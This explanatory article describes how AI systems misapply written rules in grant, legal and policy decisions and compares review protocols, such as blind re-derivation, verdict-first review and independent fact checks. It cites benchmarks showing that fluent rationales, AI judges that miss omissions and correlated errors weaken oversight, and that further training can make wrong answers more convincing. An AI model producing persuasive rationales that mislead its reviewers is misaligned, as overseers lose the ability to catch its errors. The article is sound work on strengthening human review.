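# Reviewing AI Verdicts Before Reading the Stated Rationale

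## How an AI system can cite the right rule and decide wrongly

Reviewing an AI verdict before reading its rationale is a way of supervising AI systems that apply written rules to individual cases. Benefit offices, insurers, banks and online platforms make many such decisions, such as whether an applicant qualifies, whether a policy covers a loss, or whether a post breaks the site's rules. A large language model can read the rule and the file, give an outcome and write a paragraph defending it. Usually, a person or a second AI system then reads the outcome and the paragraph together and accepts or rejects the decision. A persuasive paragraph can lead that reviewer to miss a mistake. To prevent this, the reviewer can decide the case blind, judge the outcome before seeing the argument for it, or establish the key facts separately. The value of these three protocols depends on what kinds of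 mistakes AI systems make, and how often.

### One grant application

Suppose a city offers a hardship grant to residents who lost their main income in the past 90 days. The city's guidance defines main income as a source that supplied more than half of a person's earnings over the previous year. A freelancer who lost a client 60 days ago applies. The AI system quotes the rule word for word, notes that 60 days is within the limit, writes that she has lost her main income, and approves the grant. But the invoices in her file show that the client supplied 30% of her income, so the system should have rejected her application.

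Residence, the loss of the main income and the 90-day limit are the rule's conditions, which a case must meet for the rule to apply. Severance pay is an exception, so the rule would not apply if she had received it, even if she met every condition. The deciding fact is the client's share of her income, which determines whether she meets a condition and therefore the outcome. "Approve" is the verdict, and the rationale is the text the AI system gives to support it, whether or not that text reflects how the system decided. The case record is the original documents and data, such as the invoices and the application form, as distinct from the AI system's account of them. A misapplication is a wrong verdict under a rule that the system chose and quoted correctly.

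Almost everything in this rationale is true, but half a sentence about income contains an error. The date is right, there is no severance pay, and the rule is quoted accurately, so a reviewer who looks up the rule may well stop checking there.

### Where the verdict goes wrong

That half-sentence could have come about in several ways. In the simplest, the system misreads the invoices, writes that the client supplied 80% of her earnings, and reasons correctly from that false fact. Omitting a fact can have the same effect, as when the system describes the lost client accurately but leaves out the clients who still pay her.

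A condition is stretched when the stated facts are true but do not meet it. She did lose a large, long-standing client, and the system counts that as losing her main income. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *LexAgentHallu*, a benchmark of errors by AI legal assistants under Chinese law, call this an element–fact mismatch, where "element" is the legal term for a condition. The system states the rule and its elements correctly but matches the facts to elements they do not satisfy. Their example concerns apparent agency, a doctrine that protects people who deal in good faith with someone who only seems to have authority to act for another. The AI system recites the good-faith requirement and finds it met because the other party was unaware of the problem, although, according to the case description, he knew. This example is close to a false fact, since the claim that he was unaware is false.

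A system can miss an exception, as when it approves a laid-off office worker without noticing her severance pay. It can also apply one wrongly. Suppose the freelancer's lost client had provided 70% of her income, so that she did qualify, and her bank statement lists the client's payment of her last invoice as "final settlement". A system that mistakes this for severance pay will refuse her.

Sometimes the conclusion does not follow from the system's own premises. The rationale includes both the 30% figure and the more-than-half definition, but the system approves anyway. Zhou and colleagues classify this as a syllogism error. In their example, a statute requires intent, the facts establish only negligence, and the model finds intent. A careful reader has a fair chance of catching this kind of error from the rationale alone, because the rationale contains the contradiction.

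When the case record is incomplete, comparing the rationale with it won't reveal the error, so someone has to ask for the missing documents. For example, if the freelancer uploaded only her invoices to the lost client, that client appears to be her only source of income, and a conscientious human officer would approve her too.

An ambiguous rule is a different problem from any of these. If the city had not defined main income, and the lost client had been the largest of eight and provided 30% of the applicant's earnings, one officer might read "main" as the largest single source and approve, while another might read it as more than half of her earnings and refuse. Both verdicts would be defensible, so a disagreement between the reviewer and the AI system would point to a fault in the rule, which the city should rewrite. Some verdicts are still wrong under a loosely worded rule. Zhou and colleagues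 count it as an error when a system applies an open-ended term outside its accepted limits, and no reasonable reading of "main" includes a client who paid 2% of her income.

### How often models fail in these ways

*RGDT-BENCH* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring the whole problem because it scores verdicts and their stated grounds separately. It uses 452 cases from four areas (policy questions, contracts, administrative regulations and basketball transactions), some presented in several versions with misleadingly similar passages or longer documents added. Six open-weight (publicly downloadable) models from the DeepSeek, gpt-oss and Qwen families answered each of the resulting 904 prompts 16 times.

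Each response went through five checks. The rule-use check tests whether each judgement rests on the rule that governs it, such as the definition of main income in the grant case. The condition check tests whether the response judges every required condition correctly. The evidence check tests whether the material supports those judgements, and citing the invoices is not enough to pass it. The aggregation check tests whether the response combines its judgements correctly, given that all the conditions must hold and the exception must not. The outcome check compares the verdict with the reference answer. A response has complete grounds only if it passes all five.

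On average, the models reached the correct verdict in 69.4% of responses, ranging from 43.9% for the smaller DeepSeek model to 87.7% for the larger Qwen model. Even the best model, given the governing rules, was wrong about one time in eight. Among the correct verdicts, 40.2% had incomplete grounds. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a model is right to reject a claim but gives the wrong reason. It cites a missed deadline, overlooking a valid waiver, when the sound reason was that the claimant had no coverage. Finding a flaw in a rationale therefore does not show that the verdict is wrong.

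The 40.2% is probably too high. An automatic procedure labelled the responses, and human reviewers checked 360 of them. Of those the reviewers considered complete, the procedure had labelled only 78.5% as complete. The standard is also strict. The prompts did not always ask for every ground, so a response could fail for omitting a condition that nobody would dispute, such as the freelancer's residence.

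Zhao and colleagues also tested whether 17 existing AI evaluators could tell complete grounds from incomplete ones among the correct answers. The best evaluator scored the complete response higher than the incomplete one 57.69% of the time, where guessing would yield 50%. The result was weak partly because the instructions to the AI judges tolerated harmless omissions and the labels did not.

Exceptions make rules harder for models to apply. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested ten frontier models on 1,000 conversations between a user and a chatbot, each paired with written safety policies at three levels of difficulty. The model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation violated. Rules at the first level stand alone, the second level adds exceptions and conditional requirements, and the third rewrites the policy in an invented vocabulary. GPT-5.5, which had the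 best overall score, found the exact set in 54.0% of cases at the first level, 35.3% at the second and 12.9% at the third.

Those scores understate how well the models judge individual rules, because a second-level policy has about 29 rules and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. If mistakes were independent across rules, a score of 35.3% would correspond to judging about 96% of individual rules correctly. The first-level score, with 16 rules per policy, corresponds to about the same accuracy per rule, so much of the drop between the two levels may come from longer policies. At the second level, however, exception rules become the largest source of error for most models. When Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 one rule at a time, with the related rules already sorted for it, its exact matches at that level rose to 51.5%.

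They also examined individual failures. In a common one, the model applied an exception because a single phrase resembled its wording, even though other context in the conversation ruled the exception out. The model then waived a rule that the chatbot had broken, or reported a violation of the exception itself. The phrase "final settlement" on the freelancer's bank statement could cause this kind of error. Models made similar keyword-matching errors with stand-alone rules. For example, GPT-5.5 treated a statement that the chatbot had attributed to someone else, or denied, as the chatbot's own. These case studies show that the mechanism exists but not how common it is, because they include no counts.

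*Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) uses a fictional statute for certifying spacecraft crew, with exceptions to its exceptions. A pilot needs 500 flight hours and a licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with 1,000 hours is exempt regardless. In March 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 decided 61 of 68 cases correctly, and all seven errors were rejections of eligible people. One rejected pilot was 59 and had no licence, but was exempt at any age because they had 1,000 hours. The model also failed all ten further attempts at each of the seven cases, so taking a majority vote would not have helped. Simpson and colleagues then told the model to evaluate each exemption independently. Wrong rejections fell from seven to four, but wrong approvals rose from zero to 20, and accuracy dropped from about 90% to 65%.

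In April, the same prompt sent to a model of the same name got 67 of 68 right.

Simpson and colleagues, who work at Aethis, propose the company's rule engine as the remedy. A language model translates the rule into formal logic once, and a solver then applies it to every case in the same way. The engine's perfect score on their own cases is weak evidence, because the answer key is the same set of formal rules that the engine executes. The design should still prevent conclusions that do not follow from the encoded rule, but it does much less to prevent errors about the facts. If someone enters "lost main income: yes" for the freelancer, the engine will approve her. In these tests, the engine received each applicant's details as ready-made fields, and Simpson and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test extracting such details from documents.

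*PROSLEX* (Adhikary, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) documents cases in Indian criminal law where an AI system names the right statute but supports it with the wrong facts. Legal experts went through 1,623 case documents and marked the passages that make a given statute apply. In one case, about a disturbance at a hospital, GPT-4 correctly named the section on rioting but pointed to a passage describing a scuffle, which does not establish rioting. The experts had marked a different passage, in which the accused led a group into the hospital, assaulted the chief medical officer and threatened other staff. GPT-4's verdict was in a sense right by luck, because the same reading would have misapplied the section to a scuffle that involved no group.

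It is unclear how common this is. Experts rated 49 explanations from each of four models on a scale from 0 to 4, according to how well the explanation supported the predicted statute. GPT-4 received full marks for 47 of them, while Llama 3.1 received a zero for ten, in some cases because it gave no explanation. The ratings may be generous, since one explanation with full marks supports a charge of destroying evidence with a sentence about a claim for extra compensation. The models are also old now. Zhou and colleagues tested newer ones and found a far higher rate. On average, 68% of their systems' correct answers to closed questions had at least one substantive legal error in the working. But they had kept only the closed questions that six screening models failed on all four attempts, and they counted any of 19 kinds of error, down to citing the wrong paragraph of the right article.

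### What these rates cannot show about deployed systems

A city grant office could not take any of these percentages as its own error rate, or even tell whether its own rate would be higher or lower. Some of the studies used unusually difficult questions, which raises their error rates. Zhou and colleagues selected for difficulty, and Simpson and colleagues added some of their spacecraft cases after seeing where models failed, whereas many real applications are presumably routine. Tidy inputs have the opposite effect. Zhao and colleagues supplied the relevant material as text, while an office receives scanned forms with contradictory dates and missing invoices. Zhang and colleagues removed cases that human reviewers found ambiguous, but an office has to decide those as well. None of the five studies gives a rate for verdicts that go wrong because the case record was incomplete.

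The system in use may also differ from the one in the study, even when the name is the same. The jump from 61 to 67 correct answers came with no announced change of version. Over the same weeks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 62 correct to 60. The software around the model also affects results. On a subset of the second-level policies, Claude Opus 4.7 found the exact set of violated rules in 33.3% of cases on its own and in 41.1% when it worked through Claude Code, a program that lets it proceed in steps and check intermediate results. Test software can have faults too. Simpson and colleagues first reported that GPT-5.3 solved 3 of 11 chained-exception cases, then corrected the figure to 7 after finding that their program had cut off some answers and scored them as errors.

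Zhang and colleagues did not have trained staff attempt the same task, so nobody knows whether a human policy team would do better or worse than the 35.3% exact-match score, or by how much.

The decision an applicant receives also depends on the review. If an AI system errs in 5% of cases and reviewers catch four in five of those errors, 1% of all cases end in a wrong decision. If they catch only one in five, 4% do. The benchmarks test the model without a human reviewer, so they provide at most the AI system's error rate before review. To find the error rate in its own cases, an office has to decide a sample of them from the original documents, requesting any that are missing, and compare the results with the AI system's decisions.

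## Three review protocols, step by step

An office can change its review by changing the order in which the reviewer reads the materials and what he must write down before reading the next one. The AI system, the rule and the file can stay the same. Forensic laboratories, medical researchers and software designers have developed parts of these procedures, and a grant office could borrow from them.

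### Rationale-first review

In ordinary practice, the reviewer opens the freelancer's application and sees "approve" with the system's rationale underneath. He can open the rule and the file, but he doesn't have to. He writes nothing down before reading the rationale, and then he accepts or rejects the verdict. Only a rejection counts as a disagreement, and he then either corrects the decision himself or passes it to a senior officer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) describes showing a suggestion and its explanation together from the start as a common design for AI advice, and uses it as a baseline in an experiment on choosing healthier meals.

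In the grant case, the reviewer finds that the date and the quoted rule are correct, and accepts the verdict. He would have to stop at the words "main income" and add up the invoices to find the mistake.

### Blind re-derivation

The reviewer gets the rule and the case record, but nothing from the AI system. He decides the case and writes down his verdict, the deciding fact, the document that establishes it and how sure he is. Once he has submitted this, a colleague or a program compares his verdict with the AI system's.

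Nobody has told the reviewer that the freelancer lost her main income, so he has to work it out from the invoices. He writes "reject, client supplied 30% of earnings, certain". The AI system's verdict is "approve", so the case goes to a senior officer.

Clinicians followed a similar procedure in *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), a study of AI systems that match patients to clinical trials. The clinicians read a patient's chart and one trial's eligibility criteria, then recorded a verdict before seeing anyone else's verdict or reasoning. They had to treat anything missing from the chart as unestablished. A grant office needs a similar instruction. If one reviewer assumes that an applicant had no severance pay and another wants proof, they will disagree even when the AI system has made no mistake.

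When a clinician's verdict differed from the reference verdict of a panel of five AI judges, the researchers showed the clinician the case again with the panel's reasoning. The clinician could revise the verdict, stand by it, or mark the case as ambiguous, and had to give a one-line reason. The researchers said explicitly that standing by the original verdict was acceptable. The "ambiguous" option would help a city find rules that need rewriting. But the procedure has a drawback for catching misapplications, because the person who made the disputed verdict also resolves the disagreement, and does so after reading a fluent argument against that verdict.

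When firearms examiners at the Houston Forensic Science Center verify a colleague's work blind, a third person, a manager, documents both initial conclusions before the two examiners discuss them, according to *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019). In the grant office, a senior officer could take the two verdicts and the two deciding facts, then check the invoices to settle the disputed fact before reading the AI system's paragraph.

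Software can enforce the order of review. In *DOCUEVAL*, Zhang, Lu and Zhu (2025) describe a document-assessment tool that requires reviewers to complete their own evaluation before it displays the AI's. It then shows the two evaluations side by side, with the evidence and policy clause for each criterion. They demonstrated the tool on one academic paper and did not test whether the enforced order improves decisions.

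### Verdict-first review

In this protocol, the reviewer sees the verdict ("approve"), the rule and the case record, but not the rationale. He records whether the verdict is right, wrong or impossible to judge from the file, along with the deciding fact and his confidence. He then reads the rationale and confirms or changes his judgement. If he still thinks the verdict is wrong or cannot tell, the case counts as a disagreement, and a senior officer resolves it. The senior officer should also see cases in which the reviewer first wrote "wrong" but accepted the verdict after reading the rationale, since a persuasive but mistaken rationale could cause that change.

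Hiding the AI system's rationale does not stop its verdict from influencing the reviewer. If he adds up the freelancer's invoices, he will mark the approval as wrong. But because he knows the system approved her, he may look for grounds to agree, find a large client who left 60 days ago, write "right", and never work out the 30%.

Some medical software uses a similar protocol. *Design Patterns of Human-AI Interfaces in Healthcare* (2025) describes interfaces that show the AI's result but hide the explanation until a clinician asks for it, typically because the clinician disagrees. This is meant to save time and avoid information overload. In the pattern as described, clinicians do not record a judgement first, and a clinician who wrongly agrees with the AI may never open the explanation.

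### Independent fact check

In an independent fact check, the reviewer answers questions about the case without needing to know the AI system's verdict. Someone first turns the rule into questions, with at least one for each condition and each exception. The reviewer answers them from the case record, notes which document supports each answer, and writes "not established" where none does. A colleague or a program then applies the rule to the answers. If the result differs from the AI system's verdict, or an answer contradicts a fact in the rationale, a senior officer returns to the document in question and resolves the disagreement.

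For the hardship grant, the questions might be:

- Does the applicant live in the city?
- On what date did she lose the income?
- How much did she earn from all sources in the previous year, and how much of that came from the source she lost?
- Has she received severance pay?

The answer to the third question is 30%, and the rule then requires a rejection.

*LegalGraphRAG* (2026) describes an AI system for legal reasoning with an "auditor" that takes one element of a law at a time, such as intent, and answers true or false. Taking the elements separately makes it harder to skip one. The wording of the question also matters, because "Did she lose her main income?" leaves the reviewer free to stretch the condition just as the AI system did, while asking for the two amounts does not.

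It also matters where the questions come from. A reviewer who drew them from the rationale would ask whether the client left 60 days ago and whether the rule says 90 days, and both answers are yes. The rationale doesn't give the client's share of her income, so he would have no figure to check. Questions drawn from the rule would cover that share because it is part of the definition of main income.

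In Chain-of-Verification, a language model checks its own work by drafting an answer, writing questions about the draft, and answering them, in some versions without seeing the draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023) tested the method in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models* on requests such as naming politicians born in a given city. With Llama 65B, a model that is now old, 17% of the names were correct without checking, 29% when the model wrote and answered its questions in one pass with the draft in view, and 36% when it answered them separately without the draft. Hiding the draft while the model answered the questions helped, but the model still saw the draft while writing them, so the questions would not reveal a condition that the draft had left out.

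AI reviewers seem to have particular trouble with omissions. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) planted errors in answer keys and found that models detected a wrongly included answer six to seven times as often as a missing one. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) measured how well AI reviewers could tell a flawed clinical note from an intact copy, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. Eight reviewer designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the note contained an added or altered fact, but only 0.50 to 0.63 when a fact was missing.

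The model detected omissions better when it first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. But the more sensitive of two such methods flagged only 36.9% of the notes with omissions, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of intact ones. People may not have the same trouble with omissions, since Fox and colleagues cite an earlier study in which physicians caught them about as often as other errors.

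The city's policy staff can write the questions once, before any cases arrive, and reuse them. The list is worth testing, because if it omits severance pay, every fact check will miss it.

Finally, the answers have to come from the documents. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) reports a test of Chain-of-Verification in which the models had no outside source. On questions about formation energy (the energy change when a compound forms from its elements), the error rate was 29.5% with the method and 31.3% without it, which the researchers count as no improvement.

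### Original documents or an AI summary

Reading the whole file takes time, so an office may be tempted to give reviewers an AI summary instead. If the summary wrongly states that the freelancer "lost her main client 60 days ago", a reviewer who never sees the verdict or the rationale can still believe it.

The British government has tried such summaries in asylum cases, where an interview transcript can exceed 50 pages. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that officers with summaries got through transcripts 23 minutes faster on average. But specialists had checked every summary beforehand and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete. The summaries did not cite the transcript, so officers could not easily trace a statement to its source. A small sample of decisions showed no difference in quality. The tool went into operation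 in April 2026. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Norris (2026) said that officers must still read all the evidence. EIN, a British immigration-law information service, has reported a legal opinion that officers who rely on the summaries instead may overlook relevant considerations.

A summary may mislead a reviewer even if he also has the original documents. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked AI reviewers to check answers that cited internet technical standards, some of which had been replaced by newer ones. Given the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and new standards, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught 23 of 24 outdated citations. When the researchers added a line from an incomplete register that listed the old standard as still in force, it caught only one. GPT-5.5 dropped from 23 to nine. A warning that the register was incomplete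 restored most of the lost catches for three of the four models tested, but false alarms also rose. The study used a register rather than an AI summary, and AI reviewers rather than people, but the result is still a reason to keep summaries from a reviewer until he has recorded his judgement. If he needs help with a long file, an index of its documents would be safer.

### Locking the first judgement

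A blind judgement is of little use if the reviewer can quietly rewrite it after seeing the AI system's answer. Forensic scientists faced the same problem with sequential unmasking, in which an examiner analyses a crime-scene trace before seeing the suspect's sample. The original version let examiners change their first analysis freely, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, object that documentation makes a biased change more visible but does not prevent it.

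They suggest that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add to the first analysis but not delete from it. It could also have examiners record their confidence at the start. An examiner can easily justify revising a tentative judgement. For a confident one, the laboratory might require a blind review by another examiner before any reversal, or forbid reversals.

The confidence rule suits the grant office best. Suppose the reviewer wrote "reject, 30%, certain" and wants to switch to "approve" after reading in the rationale that the client was the freelancer's "principal and long-standing source of work". He has learned no new facts, so a second reviewer should decide the case blind. If he had instead written "reject, unsure, some invoices are illegible" and found clear copies through the rationale, he would only need to note what he found and where.

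An office can leave a reviewer's first entry in place and add a dated second entry, with the reason for any change, so that he doesn't have to stand by a mistake he has just discovered. The experiment in *Contextual information in medicolegal death investigation decision-making* used a similar procedure. Participants could not alter the opinion they gave after the first set of information, but they gave a new one after the second.

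An office also has to decide the order in which reviewers read the rest of the file. CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), from an American centre for forensic statistics, presents a worksheet on which laboratories rate from 1 to 5 how biasing, objective and relevant each item is. Based on these ratings, a reviewer would read the freelancer's invoices before her covering letter about badly needing the money.

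### Recording the deciding fact

Suppose the AI system had rejected the freelancer because it misread a date and calculated that she lost the client 160 days ago. The blind reviewer also rejects her, but because the client supplied only 30% of her income. If the office compares only verdicts, it will record a match. The freelancer will get a letter with the wrong reason, and the next applicant whose dates the system misreads may lose a grant she should have had. Matches like this could be common, given how often Zhao and colleagues found correct verdicts with incomplete grounds.

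When Shah and colleagues scored their AI reviewers, they counted an outdated citation as caught only if the reviewer gave replacement as the reason, since a reviewer who objects for a different reason has not found the error. A grant office can likewise record a disagreement when the reviewer and the AI system reach the same verdict but name different deciding facts. Some of these disagreements will be harmless, because an applicant can fail two conditions and the reviewer and the AI system may each have named a different one.

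### Which failures each protocol should catch

*What the designs imply for a careful reviewer who has the original documents. This is reasoning, not an experimental finding.*

| Failure | Rationale-first | Blind re-derivation | Verdict-first | Independent fact check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False fact | Only if he opens the file | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Omitted fact | Unlikely | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the questions come from the rule |
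| Stretched condition | Possibly | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the questions ask for facts and not conclusions |
| Missed exception | Unlikely | Yes | Probably | Yes, if the questions cover it |
| Wrongly applied exception | Only if he opens the file | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| Conclusion contradicts the stated facts | Fair chance | Yes | Probably | Yes, once someone applies the rule |
| Right verdict, wrong reason | Possibly | Only if he compares deciding facts | Only if he compares deciding facts | Yes, if he compares his answers with the rationale |
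| Ambiguous rule | Unlikely | Sometimes, as a disagreement | Less often | Perhaps while writing the questions |
| Incomplete case record | No | No | No | No |

The verdict-first column is more cautious because the reviewer knows the outcome from the start.

The last row is the most serious gap. If the freelancer's invoices to her other clients are missing, a blind reviewer will approve her, a verdict-first reviewer will agree with the approval, and a fact checker will record that the lost client supplied 100% of her income. All three match the AI system, so the comparisons make a wrong decision look safer and would not prompt anyone to address the gap. The city can reduce the risk by requiring a document that covers all earnings, such as a tax return, and telling reviewers to write "not established" and request the document if it is missing.

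A reviewer who makes the same mistake as the AI system won't catch it. This is a particular danger when the reviewer is another copy of the same model. When Simpson and colleagues reran the spacecraft-crew cases that Claude Opus 4.6 had got wrong, it repeated its errors every time, so a blind second run would have confirmed them.

### Reading the rationale last

The reviewer, or whoever resolves the case, should still read the rationale eventually, since the aim is to put information in a better order rather than withhold it. *Biased and Biasing*, an article on bias in the justice system, similarly recommends that crime-scene investigators form their own hypothesis from the scene before hearing the police's.

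The AI system may have noticed something the reviewer missed. Suppose it writes in its paragraph that two clients on the freelancer's invoices are the same company under different names, and that together they supplied 60% of her income. The reviewer should then open the invoices and check the company's details. If they match, he was wrong to disagree with the approval.

Someone also has to check the rationale if the office will send it to the applicant or other officers will use it as precedent. A rejection letter with the wrong reason could lead the freelancer to appeal on the wrong point, and a loose reading of "main income" could spread to other cases even if the verdict in her case was correct.

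A rationale can look more reliable than it is. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* describes a system in which a logic solver derives verdicts from facts supplied by a language model. The researchers warn that reviewers may trust the formal derivation and check those facts less carefully. They recommend displaying the evidence at least as prominently as the solver's output.

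### Combining the protocols

One reviewer can complete all three protocols if he sees the least revealing material first. He answers the fact questions, decides the case, sees the AI system's verdict, records whether he still stands by his own decision, and then reads the rationale. He cannot reverse the order, because he can't decide the case blind after seeing the verdict.

Two people can also divide the work. One determines the amounts on the invoices, and the other applies the rule to them without seeing the AI system's output. This makes it easier to tell whether a disagreement is about the facts or the rule, but an error by the first person will mislead the second.

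An office that lacks the resources to re-derive every case blind could use verdict-first review for most cases. It could reserve blind re-derivation for reversals of confident judgements and for a random sample of all cases, including those in which the reviewer and the AI system agreed. Without the sample, the office would learn nothing about the errors that both missed.

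## Theory: when withholding the rationale should help

Delaying the rationale means the reviewer starts without information that might have helped. How much the reviewer loses depends on how well rationales help tell right verdicts from wrong ones, and on whether the reviewer could find the same information in the file.

### How much a convincing rationale proves

Suppose an AI system gets 100 of every 1,000 verdicts wrong, and a reviewer finds its rationale for one verdict convincing. How much should that lower his estimate of the chance that the verdict is wrong?

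If 100 of the 1,000 verdicts a reviewer checks are wrong, and the system writes convincing rationales for 90% of its right verdicts and 30% of its wrong ones, he will see 810 convincing rationales for right verdicts and 30 for wrong ones. Only about 3.6% of the verdicts with convincing rationales are wrong, so he has good reason to worry less when he reads one. But if the system also writes convincing rationales for 90% of its wrong verdicts, 90 of the 900 verdicts with convincing rationales are wrong. That is 10%, the same as the error rate across all verdicts, so he learns nothing about whether a verdict is right from finding its rationale convincing.

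This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability given new evidence. A 10% chance of error means odds of 1 to 9. If a text is three times as likely to accompany a right verdict as a wrong one, it lowers the odds of error to 1 to 27, or about 3.6%. If it is equally likely to accompany either, the odds stay at 1 to 9, however good it sounds. *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a blog essay, applies this to crank theories of ancient history. It argues that a reader who knows that false arguments sound just as convincing as true ones should not change his mind at all.

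The harm comes from assuming the wrong ratio. Suppose the reviewer opens the file only when he thinks the risk of error is above 5%. If he treats fluency as three times as likely with a right verdict as with a wrong one, when it is equally likely with both, he will leave the file closed in all 900 convincing cases, and 90 wrong decisions will go out.

The true ratio depends partly on how the text was written. *The Bottom Line*, another essay, describes an inquirer, who studies the evidence before writing a conclusion, and an advocate, who argues for whoever pays more. The advocate's conclusion is evidence only of who paid more. An AI system that settles on "approve" and then writes a defence resembles the advocate. Its rationale could still be some evidence for the verdict, because many false conclusions are hard to defend. But misapplications are easy to defend because most of the text can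 be true, as in the freelancer's case.

Training may also make wrong answers more convincing. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, asked AI raters to judge answers with and without the justifications that models had written for them. For one small model solving school maths problems, the raters rejected 71.7% of the wrong answers they had previously accepted once they saw the justifications. After the model was trained further on which answers people prefer, they rejected 60.2%. Across seven models, the most accurate tended to write the justifications that were least useful for telling right answers from wrong ones. The tasks were maths and quiz questions, so the size of the effect may not carry over to grant files.

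The content of a rationale might also help, even if its fluency does not. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that the content cannot help an ideal reader who already has everything the AI system had. The system produces its explanation from the case and its own prediction, so the explanation contains only information about the right answer that such a reader could extract from the case. The proof would not apply if the system had looked something up outside the case.

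Real reviewers skip pages and add up invoices wrongly. Guo and colleagues show how an explanation can help a reader who absorbs the case only imperfectly, if the explanation takes less effort to use than the case itself. The argument for withholding the rationale also depends on human limits, because an ideal reader would give the rationale's fluency the weight it deserves.

### Errors that two readers share

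Blind re-derivation gives the office a second verdict that the rationale has not influenced. Suppose a better AI system is wrong in 50 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and a blind reviewer is wrong in 10% of cases, whether or not the system is. He correctly decides 45 of the 50 cases the system got wrong, which produces 45 disagreements. A yes-or-no case has only one wrong answer, so in the other five he gives the same one as the system and nobody notices the error. He also gets 95 of the system's 950 correct cases wrong. The office therefore has 140 disagreements to resolve, 45 caused by the system's errors and 95 by the reviewer's.

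So a reviewer who makes twice as many mistakes as the AI system can still expose 90% of its errors. But if the office always sided with him, it would make 100 wrong decisions instead of 50. Unless the senior officer resolves more than about 68% of the disagreements correctly, the office would do better to keep the AI system's verdicts.

The estimate of five unseen errors is a best case because it depends on the system and the reviewer making errors independently. Suppose 20 of the files contain a letter in which a former client wrongly calls itself the applicant's main source of income, and both the system and the reviewer believe it. If their error totals stay the same, the system makes 30 other errors and the reviewer makes 80. If these fall independently across the remaining 980 files, they coincide two or three times, so about 22 of the system's errors now go unseen. An ambiguous rule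 has the same effect if both read it in a way the city did not intend.

Errors can coincide even without a common source, because some cases are hard. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 files are hard, and the system gets 30 of them wrong and the reviewer 50. Even if they err independently within that group, both will be wrong on about 15 of the hard files, plus about one of the easy ones. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) cites a 1986 experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than independence would predict.

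Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, use a formula that covers all these causes. If the system is wrong with probability *a* and the reviewer with probability *b*, and their errors have correlation ρ, then:

P(both wrong) = *ab* + ρ√(*a*(1 − *a*) × *b*(1 − *b*))

With error rates of 5% and 10%, it gives these results for 1,000 cases:

| Correlation | AI errors unseen | AI errors exposed | Reviewer errors exposed | Disagreements |
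|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| 0.1 | 12 | 38 | 88 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 18 | 32 | 82 | 114 |
| 0.54 | 40 | 10 | 60 | 70 |

The two higher correlations come from *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), which compared the planted errors that different AI reviewers found in astrophysics papers. The correlations between pairs of reviewers ranged from 0.2 to 0.54. A person and an AI system may have less in common than two AI systems do, so these values are only illustrative. As the correlation rises, disagreements become rarer and the review works less well, so an office would be wrong to take a low disagreement rate as a sign of quality.

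Measuring the overlap in errors takes many cases. In a worked example from Amoei and colleagues, a clinician errs in 9.5% of cases and a model in 7.5%, so independent errors would coincide in 0.71% of cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest that a hospital reject the model if the true rate could be more than 1.2 times that. At these error rates, a pair with truly independent errors would pass the test in only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000. A city grant office will probably never have enough checked cases to show that its reviewers err independently of its AI system.

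Showing the rationale first adds another shared cause of error. If the AI system has misread the invoices, its rationale passes the misreading on to the reviewer. Withholding the rationale removes that cause but leaves the misleading letter, the loosely worded rule and the hard cases.

An AI reviewer may share more causes of error with the system it reviews than a human reviewer does. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same wrong answer, and that more accurate models did so more often. On one benchmark, a Google model and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong. Correlated errors also limit how much adding more AI reviewers helps. By a formula that Ghanem and Al-Bander take from survey sampling, ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to about 1.8 independent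 ones, and no number of them is equivalent to more than two.

### When the rationale makes checking cheaper

A blind reviewer has to redo the whole case to check the verdict, and in the example above he caused two-thirds of the disagreements himself. A rationale can spare him much of this. If it contains both the 30% figure and the more-than-half definition, he can see the contradiction in seconds. If it cites the document that settles the case, he can open that one instead of sixty. It may also include a severance payment that he would have missed.

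*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke et al., 2023) explains overreliance as a choice between engaging with a task and accepting the AI's answer, in which people weigh the effort of each option against its likely reward. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, the theory predicts that many people will do neither. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier.

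They tested this in five experiments with 731 online participants, who had to decide which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was usually wrong in one case out of five. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw an explanation that traced the AI's path. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

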